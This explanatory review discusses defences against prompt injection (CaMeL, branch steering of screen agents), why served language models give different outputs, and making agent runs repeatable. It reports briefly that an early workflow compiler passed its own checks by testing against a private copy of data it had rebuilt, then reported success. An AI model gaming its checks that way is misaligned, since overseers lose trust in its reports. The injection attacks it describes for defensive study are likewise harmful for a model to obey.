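Tracking where data came from is called information flow control, and it long predates language models. Gyawali and colleagues propose it for NaSh, to trace an outgoing request to the files its data came from. This tracking is hard to apply precisely to an ordinary agent that makes direct calls. Suppose the model reads the notes, three emails and a web page, then writes an email address as an argument. Any of that text could have influenced the address, and the harness can't determine which text did. To be safe, the harness would have to label the address as coming from every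 source the model had read.

In CaMeL's program, the address passes from one variable to another, so the interpreter can track it exactly. This is an advantage of generated code over direct calls, though *NaSh* gives it little emphasis. The model must write the program before reading untrusted text to get this benefit. Agents that write code one action at a time, as in CodeAct, don't work in this order.

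#### Costs and gaps

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents use tools for email, banking, travel booking and similar jobs while attackers plant instructions in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

CaMeL's design rules out some of the lost tasks. If a user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email, the planner can't write the steps, because it isn't allowed to read the email. The system can't distinguish a list the user wants followed from one an attacker planted. Ordinary agents can do such tasks because they follow instructions in what they read, which also lets attackers exploit them.

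Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies. A strict policy interrupts the user often, which brings back the problem of users approving actions out of habit, while a loose one lets attacks through. CaMeL does not protect the content of an answer either. If the user asks for a summary of a document, hostile text in the document can make the summary false without changing any step of the program.

Information can also leak without being sent directly. If a program repeats a web request as many times as some private number, the website's operator can learn the number by counting the requests. CaMeL has a stricter mode that labels everything inside a loop or branch according to the data controlling that loop or branch. This catches more of these leaks but also blocks more legitimate actions.

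### Planning clicks in advance

CaMeL's method fits screen agents poorly because they normally have to see the screen before deciding where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) gets around this by having the planner write all the possible steps beforehand, including branches for situations such as a login page or a warning box. A separate model then looks at the screen to find the controls and report which situation has arisen, but it can't add steps to the plan.

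A hostile page can still influence the run. It could display a fake warning box, so that the agent takes a branch that the planner intended for a real one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The agent takes only steps in the approved plan, but the attacker chooses which ones. A page could also make one button look like another, so that the agent clicks the wrong one while following the plan exactly. Foerster and colleagues conclude that screen agents need further defences against such attacks.

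On OSWorld, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, although some smaller open models did better with it than without. CaMeL kept about 92% of the undefended agent's success rate on AgentDojo. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests and models differ, but one would expect a larger loss when an agent can't revise its plan after seeing the screen.

### If nobody reads the script

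*NaSh* relies on the idea that users can inspect code. Many can't, and those who can often don't, as the studies of people checking generated code and agent runs found. Attacks make inspection harder, because an attacker has a reason to make a harmful line look routine, while an accidental fault may be conspicuous. An unread script is no safer than an unread direct call, and it may be more dangerous because one approval covers all of its steps.

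This objection shows that human reading can't be a main defence, but software can also check scripts. An analyser such as SaSh can report that a script might delete files outside its folder, and CaMeL's interpreter can block an attempt to send a document to a stranger. Both apply the same checks to the hundredth script as to the first. A person still has to define what counts as harm, but a developer can do this once for many users by writing a policy.

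A sandbox can restrict a script that nobody understands. A user who asked for the log files to be deleted could confine the run to /logs, and a hostile line that tried to copy a private key or contact a stranger's server would fail even if nobody had read it. The same limit would protect a user whose agent deletes files by direct calls or in a file manager. It would not stop a hostile line from deleting `notes.txt`, which is inside the permitted folder. To guard against that loss, somebody has to check the rule for choosing files or keep the old versions so that the user can restore them.

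## Why a served model gives different answers to the same input

*NaSh* objects to calls and clicks partly because a rerun may not reproduce an agent's fault. Gyawali and colleagues attribute this to "inherent nondeterminism in state-of-the-art LLM serving techniques". If the nondeterminism is inherent, no improvement in serving will make reruns dependable.

### Four sources of difference

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a served model's output as a function. In slightly simplified form, it is:

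y = F(x, s, M, D, B)

Here x is the prompt, s is the seed that determines the random numbers used to draw tokens, and M is the model's code and weights. D is the serving set-up, including the software and the GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. B is whatever else the server is doing at the time, such as answering other people's requests. The output y can change for four reasons:

- **Sampling.** At temperatures above zero, the server draws tokens by chance, so runs with different seeds usually diverge.
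- **Numerical differences in serving.** A change in D or B can alter the rounding errors in the model's arithmetic.
- **A changed model.** A company can put new weights behind an existing name.
- **A changed prompt.** A harness may add the time or a new identifier to the prompt. The user typed the same request, but the model receives different text.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, roughly measured how much responses vary by sending prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI hosts, and counting distinct responses as a share of all runs. The share was 24% for exact repeats at temperature zero, 57% when the wording varied slightly between runs, and 99% for exact repeats at a temperature of 0.7. The paper mixes up two releases of the other model it tested, so its figures warrant some caution.

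Sampling doesn't have to make runs unrepeatable. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, can add a number gᵢ to each token's score and choose the token with the largest value of

zᵢ/τ + gᵢ

If the numbers gᵢ follow a Gumbel distribution, this method picks each token with exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang calculates these numbers from the seed. The same scores and seed therefore always give the same token.

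Users can guard against a changed prompt by saving and resending the exact text, and against a changed model by keeping a copy of the weights, if the developer has published them. Numerical differences are harder to control because they arise inside the server.

### Rounded addition depends on order

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round the result of each operation. With four significant digits, the same three numbers can have two different sums:

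```
(1230 + 23.4) + 23.4  ->  1253 + 23.4  ->  1276
1230 + (23.4 + 23.4)  ->  1230 + 46.8  ->  1277
```

The exact sum is 1276.8. In the first line, rounding discards 0.4 after each addition. In the second, the two small numbers combine before any rounding.

The longer a sum is, the more results it can give depending on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test with eight numbers that should add to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

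Language models often use a coarser format called BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits. The next number after 1 in this format is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 to 1. If the computer adds them to 1 one at a time, each result rounds back to 1. If it adds them to each other first, their sum is large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078125. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same result.

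### How other people's requests change the order

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, but it can use each read for many requests at once. Servers therefore process requests in batches, with requests joining and leaving all the time. In *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), adding an eleventh request to a batch of ten raised total output from 845 to 931 tokens per second and hardly slowed the other requests.

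The arithmetic runs in small GPU programs. Engineers call these kernels, but they have nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system. To save time, a GPU program may divide its work differently for different batch sizes, which can change a model's answer as follows:

1. A user sends a request when the server is quiet. Many of the GPU's cores would be idle, so the program splits each long sum among several cores and then adds their subtotals.
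2. The user sends the same request when the server is busy. There is now enough work for every core, so a single core calculates each sum from beginning to end.
3. The two orders of addition round differently. The small discrepancies pass through the model's layers and slightly change the scores of the candidate tokens.
4. The same token usually still has the highest score. If two tokens are close, however, the other one may come out ahead.
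5. The model generates the rest of its answer from different text, so the two answers can drift far apart.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a flip, in which two runs of one model had produced identical text up to this point:

| Next token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

At temperature zero, the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". In the first run, "know" was almost six percentage points ahead, so the chosen token can change in BF16 even without an exact tie.

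Besides batch size, the way a server groups the additions can depend on whether it processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. This can affect agents because the harness sends a growing prompt at every step, and the server may or may not still have the calculations for the earlier part.

### How much the answers change

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

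Both continuations are true, and some of the 80 texts may state the same facts in different words. But rounding can also change final answers. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on an SGLang server changed a model's answers to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) in the GSM8K test.

Any one token rarely flips. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. In most of the cases they show, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, they rarely matched again for more than a few tokens. Long outputs are therefore more likely to differ than short ones, because they have more tokens that could flip.

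#### Effects on test scores

Yuan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) measured the effect on accuracy. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, on 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. FP16 is another 16-bit format that keeps more digits than BF16 but covers a smaller range of numbers.

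| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The paper's summary describes the largest standard deviation, 9.15 points, as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which makes the spread sound smaller than it was. The best and worst of the 12 results must have been at least 17 points apart. However, the test is so small that each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. Many individual answers can change even when the average barely does, which matters to a user investigating one faulty run.

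The two DeepSeek models, which vary most, write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so there are more tokens that a rounding error could change. Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' top two candidates for the next token often had nearly equal probabilities.

Higher precision makes flips less common. On the 500 problems, over 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's outputs diverged at some point when it ran in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. LayerCast, a compromise by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged. Neither method guarantees identical output, because the order of additions can still change.

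### Two incomplete explanations

#### Parallel processing

A common explanation is that GPUs are unpredictable by nature. *A question on determinism*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, mentions "inherent non determinism in GPU calculations". According to this explanation, thousands of cores work at once and add their results in the order they finish, which is unpredictable. Yuan and colleagues likewise write that thread scheduling, the timing of parallel work, determines the order.

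Thinking Machines Lab quotes their account and shows that it misses the main cause. When the lab multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. The order of additions depends on timing only if a program uses atomic addition, an operation that lets each core add to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The programs that calculate a language model's next token normally don't use it.

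The lab multiplied one row of numbers by a grid, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. Changing the batch size changed the results for that row by up to 1,669, in sums whose terms were as large as a million. Repeating the test gives the same difference. A server can therefore return the same outputs whenever it receives the same set of requests and still seem random to each user, because the batch size depends on other people's requests, which the user can't control.

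Timing can still matter in some set-ups. For example, vLLM, another popular serving program, uses atomic addition in a calculation for LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust a model (*Batch Invariance*, vLLM documentation). Its batch-invariant mode replaces this with addition in a fixed order.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

*NaSh* relied on a different explanation. One of the blog posts it cites is Sherman Chann's "Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE" (2023). A sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

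*From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023), which *NaSh* cites, describes how this could make one user's answer depend on another's request. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can take from a group. If an expert has room for 100 tokens and 120 would go to it, some don't get a place, and which ones miss out may depend on tokens from other requests. The model is then deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single request.

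This mechanism is real, but it requires a capacity limit and groups that mix different requests. Puigcerver and colleagues mention it while comparing model designs. Their main experiments are on image classification, and they didn't test whether it causes the variation in served language models.

Later evidence shows that routing to experts isn't the general cause. Models without experts, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, also vary from run to run. Qwen3-235B has experts, but all 1,000 of its texts about Feynman were identical when Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of additions. Experts may make the effects of rounding errors worse, since these errors can flip a near-tie between two experts just as they can between two tokens. Chann may still have been right about GPT-4 in 2023, because OpenAI hasn't published enough about that model to tell.

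### Fixing the order of additions

A server is batch-invariant if other activity on it never changes the answer to a request. In the notation above, this means that

F(x, s, M, D, B) = F(x, s, M, D, B′)

for every pair of server states B and B′. To achieve this, the GPU programs have to add the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size.

Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, is the hardest case. With 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary GPU program might divide a sum into four parts of 250 when the server is quiet and two parts of 500 when it is busier. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the parts instead of their number. With a size of 256, the program makes three parts of 256 and one of 232 however busy the server is, and it can still spread them over several cores.

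#### The cost in speed

Fixing the order of the arithmetic rules out some of the fastest ways to do it, and estimates of the slowdown differ widely. *BlockLock* (2026), which proposes a faster method, measured vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Xin and colleagues measured both that mode and SGLang's equivalent.

| Source | What it tested | Deterministic mode compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Its own early version for vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
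| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B | 34% slower on average |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | More than twice the latency |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, two larger models | 1.6 to 6.3 times the latency |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, two larger models | 2.8 to 10.3 times the latency |

Part of the difference probably comes from model size and the number of GPUs. LMSYS used a small model on one GPU, while Xin and colleagues split models with 30 and 70 billion parameters across four GPUs and varied the traffic. LMSYS's average also leaves out its slowest configuration.

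One request that needs deterministic output can slow down the others in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests in SGLang, and only one needed deterministic output. Total output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second because the whole batch had to use the slower GPU programs.

Several newer methods cost much less:

- LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues propose, generates tokens at full speed and then checks them in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs from the check, the server discards it and everything after it, and continues from the last match. More than half of the requests need no such correction, and requests that don't need repeatability skip the check.
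- *BlockLock* keeps the shape of the batch constant so that the GPU programs always divide the work in the same way. This adds 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's latency. *CoRun* (2026) pursues the same idea by padding batches to a repeatable shape.
- Detent, Xin and colleagues' system, keeps many of the fast GPU programs but stops the server from switching between them as the batch changes. Its latency is 1.04 to 1.17 times that of normal serving, after tuning for each workload.

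#### Support in vLLM and SGLang

Both vLLM and SGLang include a deterministic mode, but it is off by default. In vLLM, the operator turns it on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. The feature is still in beta, and its developers list the models they have tested, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes the equivalent option, `--enable-deterministic-inference`. With this option, the server uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another, so responses should repeat even at higher temperatures.

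LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Turning it on after a fault may not reproduce the fault, because the mode fixes one order of additions, which may not be the order the server used in the original run. To make a run reproducible, the operator has to enable the mode before the run starts.

The modes work better for some models than for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that a model gave to all possible next tokens when the same prompt ran alone and in different batches. The table shows how many of 296 comparisons matched exactly. Where the table gives two numbers, the result depended on which software calculated attention.

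| Server and mode | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 or 242 |
| SGLang, normal | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 or 256 |

Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so the result doesn't contradict vLLM's documentation. The test is also stricter than most users need, since two sets of scores can differ slightly and still lead to the same token. But the result shows that an operator shouldn't assume the mode works for an untested model.

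Qin and colleagues' own server, Vosti, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It comes with a computer-checked proof that a request's scores don't depend on how the server schedules or batches it, though the proof assumes that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly. In their tests, Vosti was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than normal serving.

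Batch invariance also assumes that D, the serving set-up, stays the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that outputs can still change with the number of GPUs sharing a model. Different types of GPU can also round differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, which gets identical results across GPU types by restricting the arithmetic to one standard operation.

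### What hosted services offer

Someone who runs an open model can switch on a deterministic mode. In a hosted service, the company controls the servers, so customers can't do this and have to rely on whatever settings it provides for temperature, seeds and model versions.

A temperature of zero removes deliberate randomness, but Anthropic no longer allows it for its newer models, so customers can't turn off sampling there.

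A seed can make the random draws repeatable, but it doesn't control the scores. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it promised only a best effort to return the same output. Responses also included a fingerprint of the serving configuration, which helped customers notice when OpenAI had changed it. AI Singapore's *Avoidable and Unavoidable Randomness in GPT-4o* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's output still varied with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, and suggests that OpenAI might not be able to fix this. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment six months later showed that a fix was possible for at least one large model.

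Dated model names guard against an unannounced change of model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered names such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which refers to one version, alongside shorter names that they can redirect to a newer one. A dated name does not specify the GPUs, the serving software or the other requests in the batch, so a customer who fixes the version, the seed and the temperature can still receive different text. The dated name also stops working when the company retires the model.

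### Is the nondeterminism inherent?

"Inherent" is too strong a word for what Gyawali and colleagues describe. The same additions in the same order give the same result, and a server can keep the order fixed if its operator accepts slower performance. But they are right that most users can't count on a hosted model to repeat a response, and their paper appeared in June 2025, three months before Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS published their results.

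DeepSeek built batch-invariant GPU programs for all of DeepSeek-V4, a large mixture-of-experts model, partly because they make faults easier to find. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the effect on performance as minimal but gives no overall figure. If methods such as Detent work as well on other companies' systems, lost performance will become a weaker reason to leave serving nondeterministic.

Even a deterministic server repeats its output only when it receives the same prompt. During an agent's run, a new timestamp or a different tool result changes the prompt, so batch invariance alone can't make the whole run repeatable.

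## Repeating a task: fresh agent runs and stored scripts

A user who asks an agent to clear out /logs on Monday and again a week later may want the second run to match the first in any of three respects:

- **Text.** The model writes the same tokens, including its reasoning and its closing message.
- **Actions.** The agent makes the same calls, with the same arguments, in the same order.
- **Outcome.** The computer ends up in the same state, with the same files deleted and the same files kept.

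If two runs start from the same state, the same text leads to the same actions, and normally to the same outcome. However, different text can lead to the same actions, and different actions can lead to the same outcome. For example, deleting `error.log` before `app.log` leaves the folder in the same state as deleting them in the reverse order. Someone who wants a tidy folder needs only the outcome to repeat, but someone trying to reproduce a fault also needs the actions to repeat, because one of them may be the fault.

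Many tests record only whether a run passed, even though two runs that fail the same test can leave different damage behind.

### Small differences over many steps

Suppose that at each step a repeat run makes the same decision as the original with probability p, independently of the other steps. The probability that a run of n steps repeats in full is then

pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 50, this comes to about 61%. With 200 steps it falls to 13%. For a 50-step run to repeat 95% of the time, p would have to be about 0.999.

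The steps in a real run aren't independent. Each decision becomes part of the prompt for the next, so runs that have differed once are more likely to differ again. Some decisions are also much more likely to vary than others. If an agent makes 50 decisions per run and they match 99% of the time on average, the whole run could repeat anywhere from 50% to 99% of the time. The rate is 50% if 49 of the decisions always match and the other matches half the time. It is 99% if one run in a hundred differs at every step and the rest match completely.

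The formula also doesn't measure whether the agent succeeds. An agent can find a faulty function by searching for its name or by opening the file where it expects the function to be, and it may repair the fault either way.

### What happens when agents run again

#### Coding tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how soon runs diverge. They gave coding agents 500 software problems from the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Each combination attempted every problem ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

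With DeepSWE-preview in a small harness named nano-agent, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the default temperature of 1.0, and token 56 at temperature zero. With Qwen3-32B, the median rose from token 9 to token 32. Fifty-six tokens is only two or three sentences, so even at temperature zero the runs had probably diverged before the agent's first tool call.

Two runs by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero show how a difference can grow. The task was to change part of Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "search" run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The "check" run searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Token 94 may not explain the different outcomes, because the runs could also have diverged at any later step, and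 one pair is not enough to estimate how often each wording leads to success.

Success or failure repeated more often than the text did.

| Agent | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview solved 37% of the problems in some runs but not others, and Devstral-2 did so for 27% (the second-to-last column minus the last). On the rest, the agent succeeded every time or failed every time. If DeepSWE-preview's chance of success were 34.4% on every problem, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them five times in a row. Many problems must therefore be so easy or so hard for a given agent that the exact steps it takes make little difference.

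Setting the temperature to zero made one of the models solve fewer problems. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its default temperature and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 did about equally well at both settings. Total scores did not become steadier at zero either. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, their standard deviation over the ten runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

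#### Tool calls

A coding agent's tools can add to the variation between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) removed this source of variation by using ten simulated tools that always give the same answer to the same request. Six models carried out 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times each at a temperature of 1.0.

To compare two runs, Yagubyan listed the names of the tools in the order the agent used them and calculated

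similarity = 1 − d/L

where L is the length of the longer list and d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. If one run lists a folder and deletes two files, and another does the same and then lists the folder again, d is 1, L is 4 and the similarity is 0.75.

The average similarity was 0.87. A separate score for how well the arguments matched averaged 0.69, and the final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Arguments varied most when the request was vague, as in "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The argument score was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for the others.

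When a model used similar sequences of tools from run to run, it got the task right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when the sequences varied more. Part of this gap comes from the marking scheme, which failed any run that left out a required tool. Variation in the arguments had no significant relation to success, but this may not hold for other tools. Many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters, whereas a different path given to `delete_file` would delete a different file.

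#### Medical orders

An agent can also act differently each time it repeats a task and still get the same verdict. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested two small open models on 50 tasks in a simulated medical record system, where an agent can order tests, request medicines and refer patients. They ran each task five times with identical inputs and compared the orders.

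With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, 43 of the tasks led to an order in at least one run, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks, the model placed an order in some runs but not in others. In 28, the test, a recorded value, the medicine or the dose changed between runs. Yet in 22 of the 43, the benchmark recorded the same failure for all five runs. At a temperature of 0.05, the orders differed in 11 of 21 tasks. The other model, Qwen3-4B, varied less. Its orders differed in 3 of 20 tasks at 0.05 and 10 of 20 at 0.7.

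These rates don't carry over to stronger agents, because the researchers used compressed versions of the models, which passed only 18% to 31% of their runs. No model passed all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered, so the study shows only that agents fail in different ways. Failures are still what matter for the objection in *NaSh* that a user can't reliably reproduce an agent's fault.

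Bellibatlu and colleagues also sent the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero. In all 12 set-ups, repeating a prompt gave the same response each time if the computer was otherwise idle, but in four of them responses varied when other requests were running at the same time. This is consistent with batching affecting how numbers are rounded.

#### Changes on the computer

Even a deterministic model may choose a different action if its input changes. A screenshot may include a clock, a directory listing may include file sizes and dates, and a web page may show a different advertisement on each visit. The studies of tool calls and medical orders kept these details constant, which a user at an ordinary computer can't do.

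### Taking the model out of later runs

With a stored script, the model's choices happen once, before the first run. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, compare this to compiling a program, in which software translates source code once and the computer then runs the result as often as needed. Their system works as follows:

1. A person writes a specification of the job in a structured format.
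2. Software selects tested templates and modules, for example for connecting to a database, and builds a prompt from them.
3. The model writes only the part that is specific to this job, usually 20 to 50 lines, which the software inserts into the template.
4. The code goes through four checks. A security check scans it for dangerous patterns, such as commands built from untrusted input. A syntax check confirms that it is well formed and uses the right types of data. An execution check runs it in a sandbox on sample inputs. An accuracy check compares its results with known correct answers.
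5. If the code fails a check, the model receives the errors and writes a new version. Code that passes all four goes into use.

Writing the code takes about 9,600 tokens, once. In a test on choosing and calling functions, asking a model directly took 552 tokens per request. If each later run of the code takes no tokens, the number of requests at which the two costs are equal is

9,600 / 552 ≈ 17

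After 1,000 requests, the compiled version has used 57 times fewer tokens. It also gave the same result every time for the same input, whereas direct requests to the model at temperature zero did so 95% of the time.

The method completed 384 of the 400 tasks in this test. In the other 16, the code ran without an error but returned wrong values, which only the accuracy check caught. That check requires correct answers for comparison, and someone making a casual request seldom has them. For the log-file script, the equivalent would be a sample folder with a list of the files the script must keep.

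Stored scripts work poorly for some jobs. On 5,680 invoices, a program with fixed rules extracted only 20.3% of the key fields correctly, because layouts and wording vary so much between suppliers. A second version kept the overall procedure in code but called a model to read each invoice, with a fixed prompt and output format. It extracted 80.0% of the fields correctly, the same as asking the model directly. This version repeats its steps in the same order, but the model's readings can still vary between runs.

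#### Compiling from a page

*Agentic Compilation* applies the same idea to web browsing. The model receives the user's request and a simplified copy of a page, and writes a list of browser steps, including any loops, in a single reply. A person can check and edit the list before ordinary software carries it out.

The model produced a valid list in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting data, 8 of 10 at filling in forms and 47 of 50 at identifying the technology behind a site. Valid lists gave the right result 95% to 98% of the time. The tests came from the author's company, Selfotix, and used private business pages, so outsiders can't easily check them.

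If a button is missing, the run stops. The paper also describes a design in which a model would find the replacement button without changing the order of the steps, but it gives no results for this repair.

#### Compiling from recorded runs

A recorded run includes detours as well as necessary steps, and the order of its steps may be accidental. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) uses several runs of the same task to separate the necessary steps from the detours. The system makes a step depend on an earlier one only if it uses a value that could only have come from that earlier step. For instance, a payment request needs the access token that the login returned, so the login has to come first.

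In one task, an agent had to request money through Venmo, a payment app. Three recorded runs made 34 calls in total, about half of them to look up documentation. The compiled workflow needs 11 calls for the same three requests if the user is already logged in.

El Yadouni and Li tested each of only three requests with a workflow limited to the paths found in the other two runs. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks, including all seven on two requests but only one of seven on the third. In the third request, the recipient was in the phone's contacts but not among the user's Venmo friends, and neither of the other runs had searched the contacts. The workflow stopped without requesting money from anyone. The researchers also wrote the rules that interpret each request by hand, so the score doesn't measure the compiler alone.

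El Yadouni and Li's system refused to compile another task, which updated a Spotify playlist using the songs on a to-do list, because the recorded runs didn't show whether the agent was adding the songs or removing them. A model asked to write a script could easily have guessed. They don't report the resources used for compiling, so the drop from 34 calls to 11 isn't evidence that the system uses fewer resources overall.

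#### Leaving a few choices to a model

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, also start from recorded runs, but they make every remaining use of a model explicit. Each step in a workflow has one of three types:

- EXECUTE runs ordinary code, such as a calculation or a call to an app.
- DECIDE asks a model a question with a limited range of answers, usually a choice from a list.
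- GENERATE asks a model for free text, which can't determine the next step.

A request to move an alarm might need a DECIDE step, in which the model decides whether the user means the wake-up alarm or the bedtime one. The step lists the allowed answers, and the run fails if the model gives any other. A reader can therefore find every model call in the workflow, and where each answer leads, before it runs. The model could still pick the wake-up alarm in one run and the bedtime alarm in the next.

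The researchers compiled workflows for three kinds of task in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The workflow for removing songs released before a given year needed no model. Following artists of a given genre took one model decision per run, and moving an alarm took two. On 30 new instances, the workflows succeeded 30 times and the original agent 29 times. The median workflow run took 0.6 seconds, compared with 46 for the agent, and cost 98 times less. Including the cost of the recorded runs and the compilation, a workflow paid for itself after 31 to 50 uses.

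The new instances had different users and data, but the recorded runs given to the compiler already included every form of the instructions. The result therefore shows that the workflows could handle new data, but not that they could handle new kinds of request.

In an early trial, the compiler passed its own checks without touching the music app. It rebuilt the artists from the recorded runs as a private copy, tested its workflow against that copy and reported success. García-Carrasco and colleagues then added a rule that every value a workflow reads must come from the real system.

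### Three ways to run it again

Gyawali and colleagues write that generated code "can be re-executed predictably even if the underlying LLM is nondeterministic". How predictably it runs depends on what has changed since the first run.

| Case | Text of the script | Actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same script, same state | Same | Same, if every input is the same | Same, on the same condition |
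| Same script, changed files or pages | Same | May differ | May differ |
| Newly generated script | May differ | May differ | May differ |

#### The same script in the same state

A script's inputs include more than the files it reads. A script that deletes logs older than a week depends on the clock, and the log-file loop depends on a shell setting that controls whether `*` includes hidden files. Program versions, random numbers and replies from the network can matter too. If all these inputs stay the same and the script doesn't call a model, it will reproduce a fault every time it runs. The claim in *NaSh* holds in this case.

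Returning to the starting state takes some work, because the first run has changed it. If a user runs the log-file loop twice, the second run has nothing to delete. The user has to restore the files or work on a copy, so the undo system in *NaSh* is important for repeatability as well as for repairing damage.

Replaying a saved list of direct calls from the same starting state would also have the same effect each time. For example, the harness can resend the call to delete `/logs/app.log` without running the model again. Scripts are therefore more repeatable than a fresh agent run, but no more repeatable than replaying the calls from an earlier run.

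#### The same script after something has changed

People usually save a script to use on new files, so whether it works on those files matters most in practice. Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to verify that a script will work with different inputs and in a different environment.

An unchanged script keeps applying the same rule even if the rule no longer fits. Suppose an update makes the server write its logs to files such as `app-monday.txt`. The log-file loop then matches none of the new logs, deletes nothing and finishes with the exit code for success, so the user gets no warning that the disk is filling up.

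Scripts for web pages are especially fragile. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) shows a conventional test script that finds a link by its position as the fifth item of a list in the page header. If the site owner inserts another item above it, the script clicks the wrong link. If the owner removes the list, the script stops with an error, which is safer.

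*PreAct* (2026) detects more of these silent errors and stops the replay. Its stored programs, such as one for adding a contact on a phone, describe what the screen should contain at each stage and check the live screen against that description before every action. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that a mismatch returns control to the agent, and that replays that go as expected are 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent. The check can't detect a change in the user's needs if the screen stays the same.

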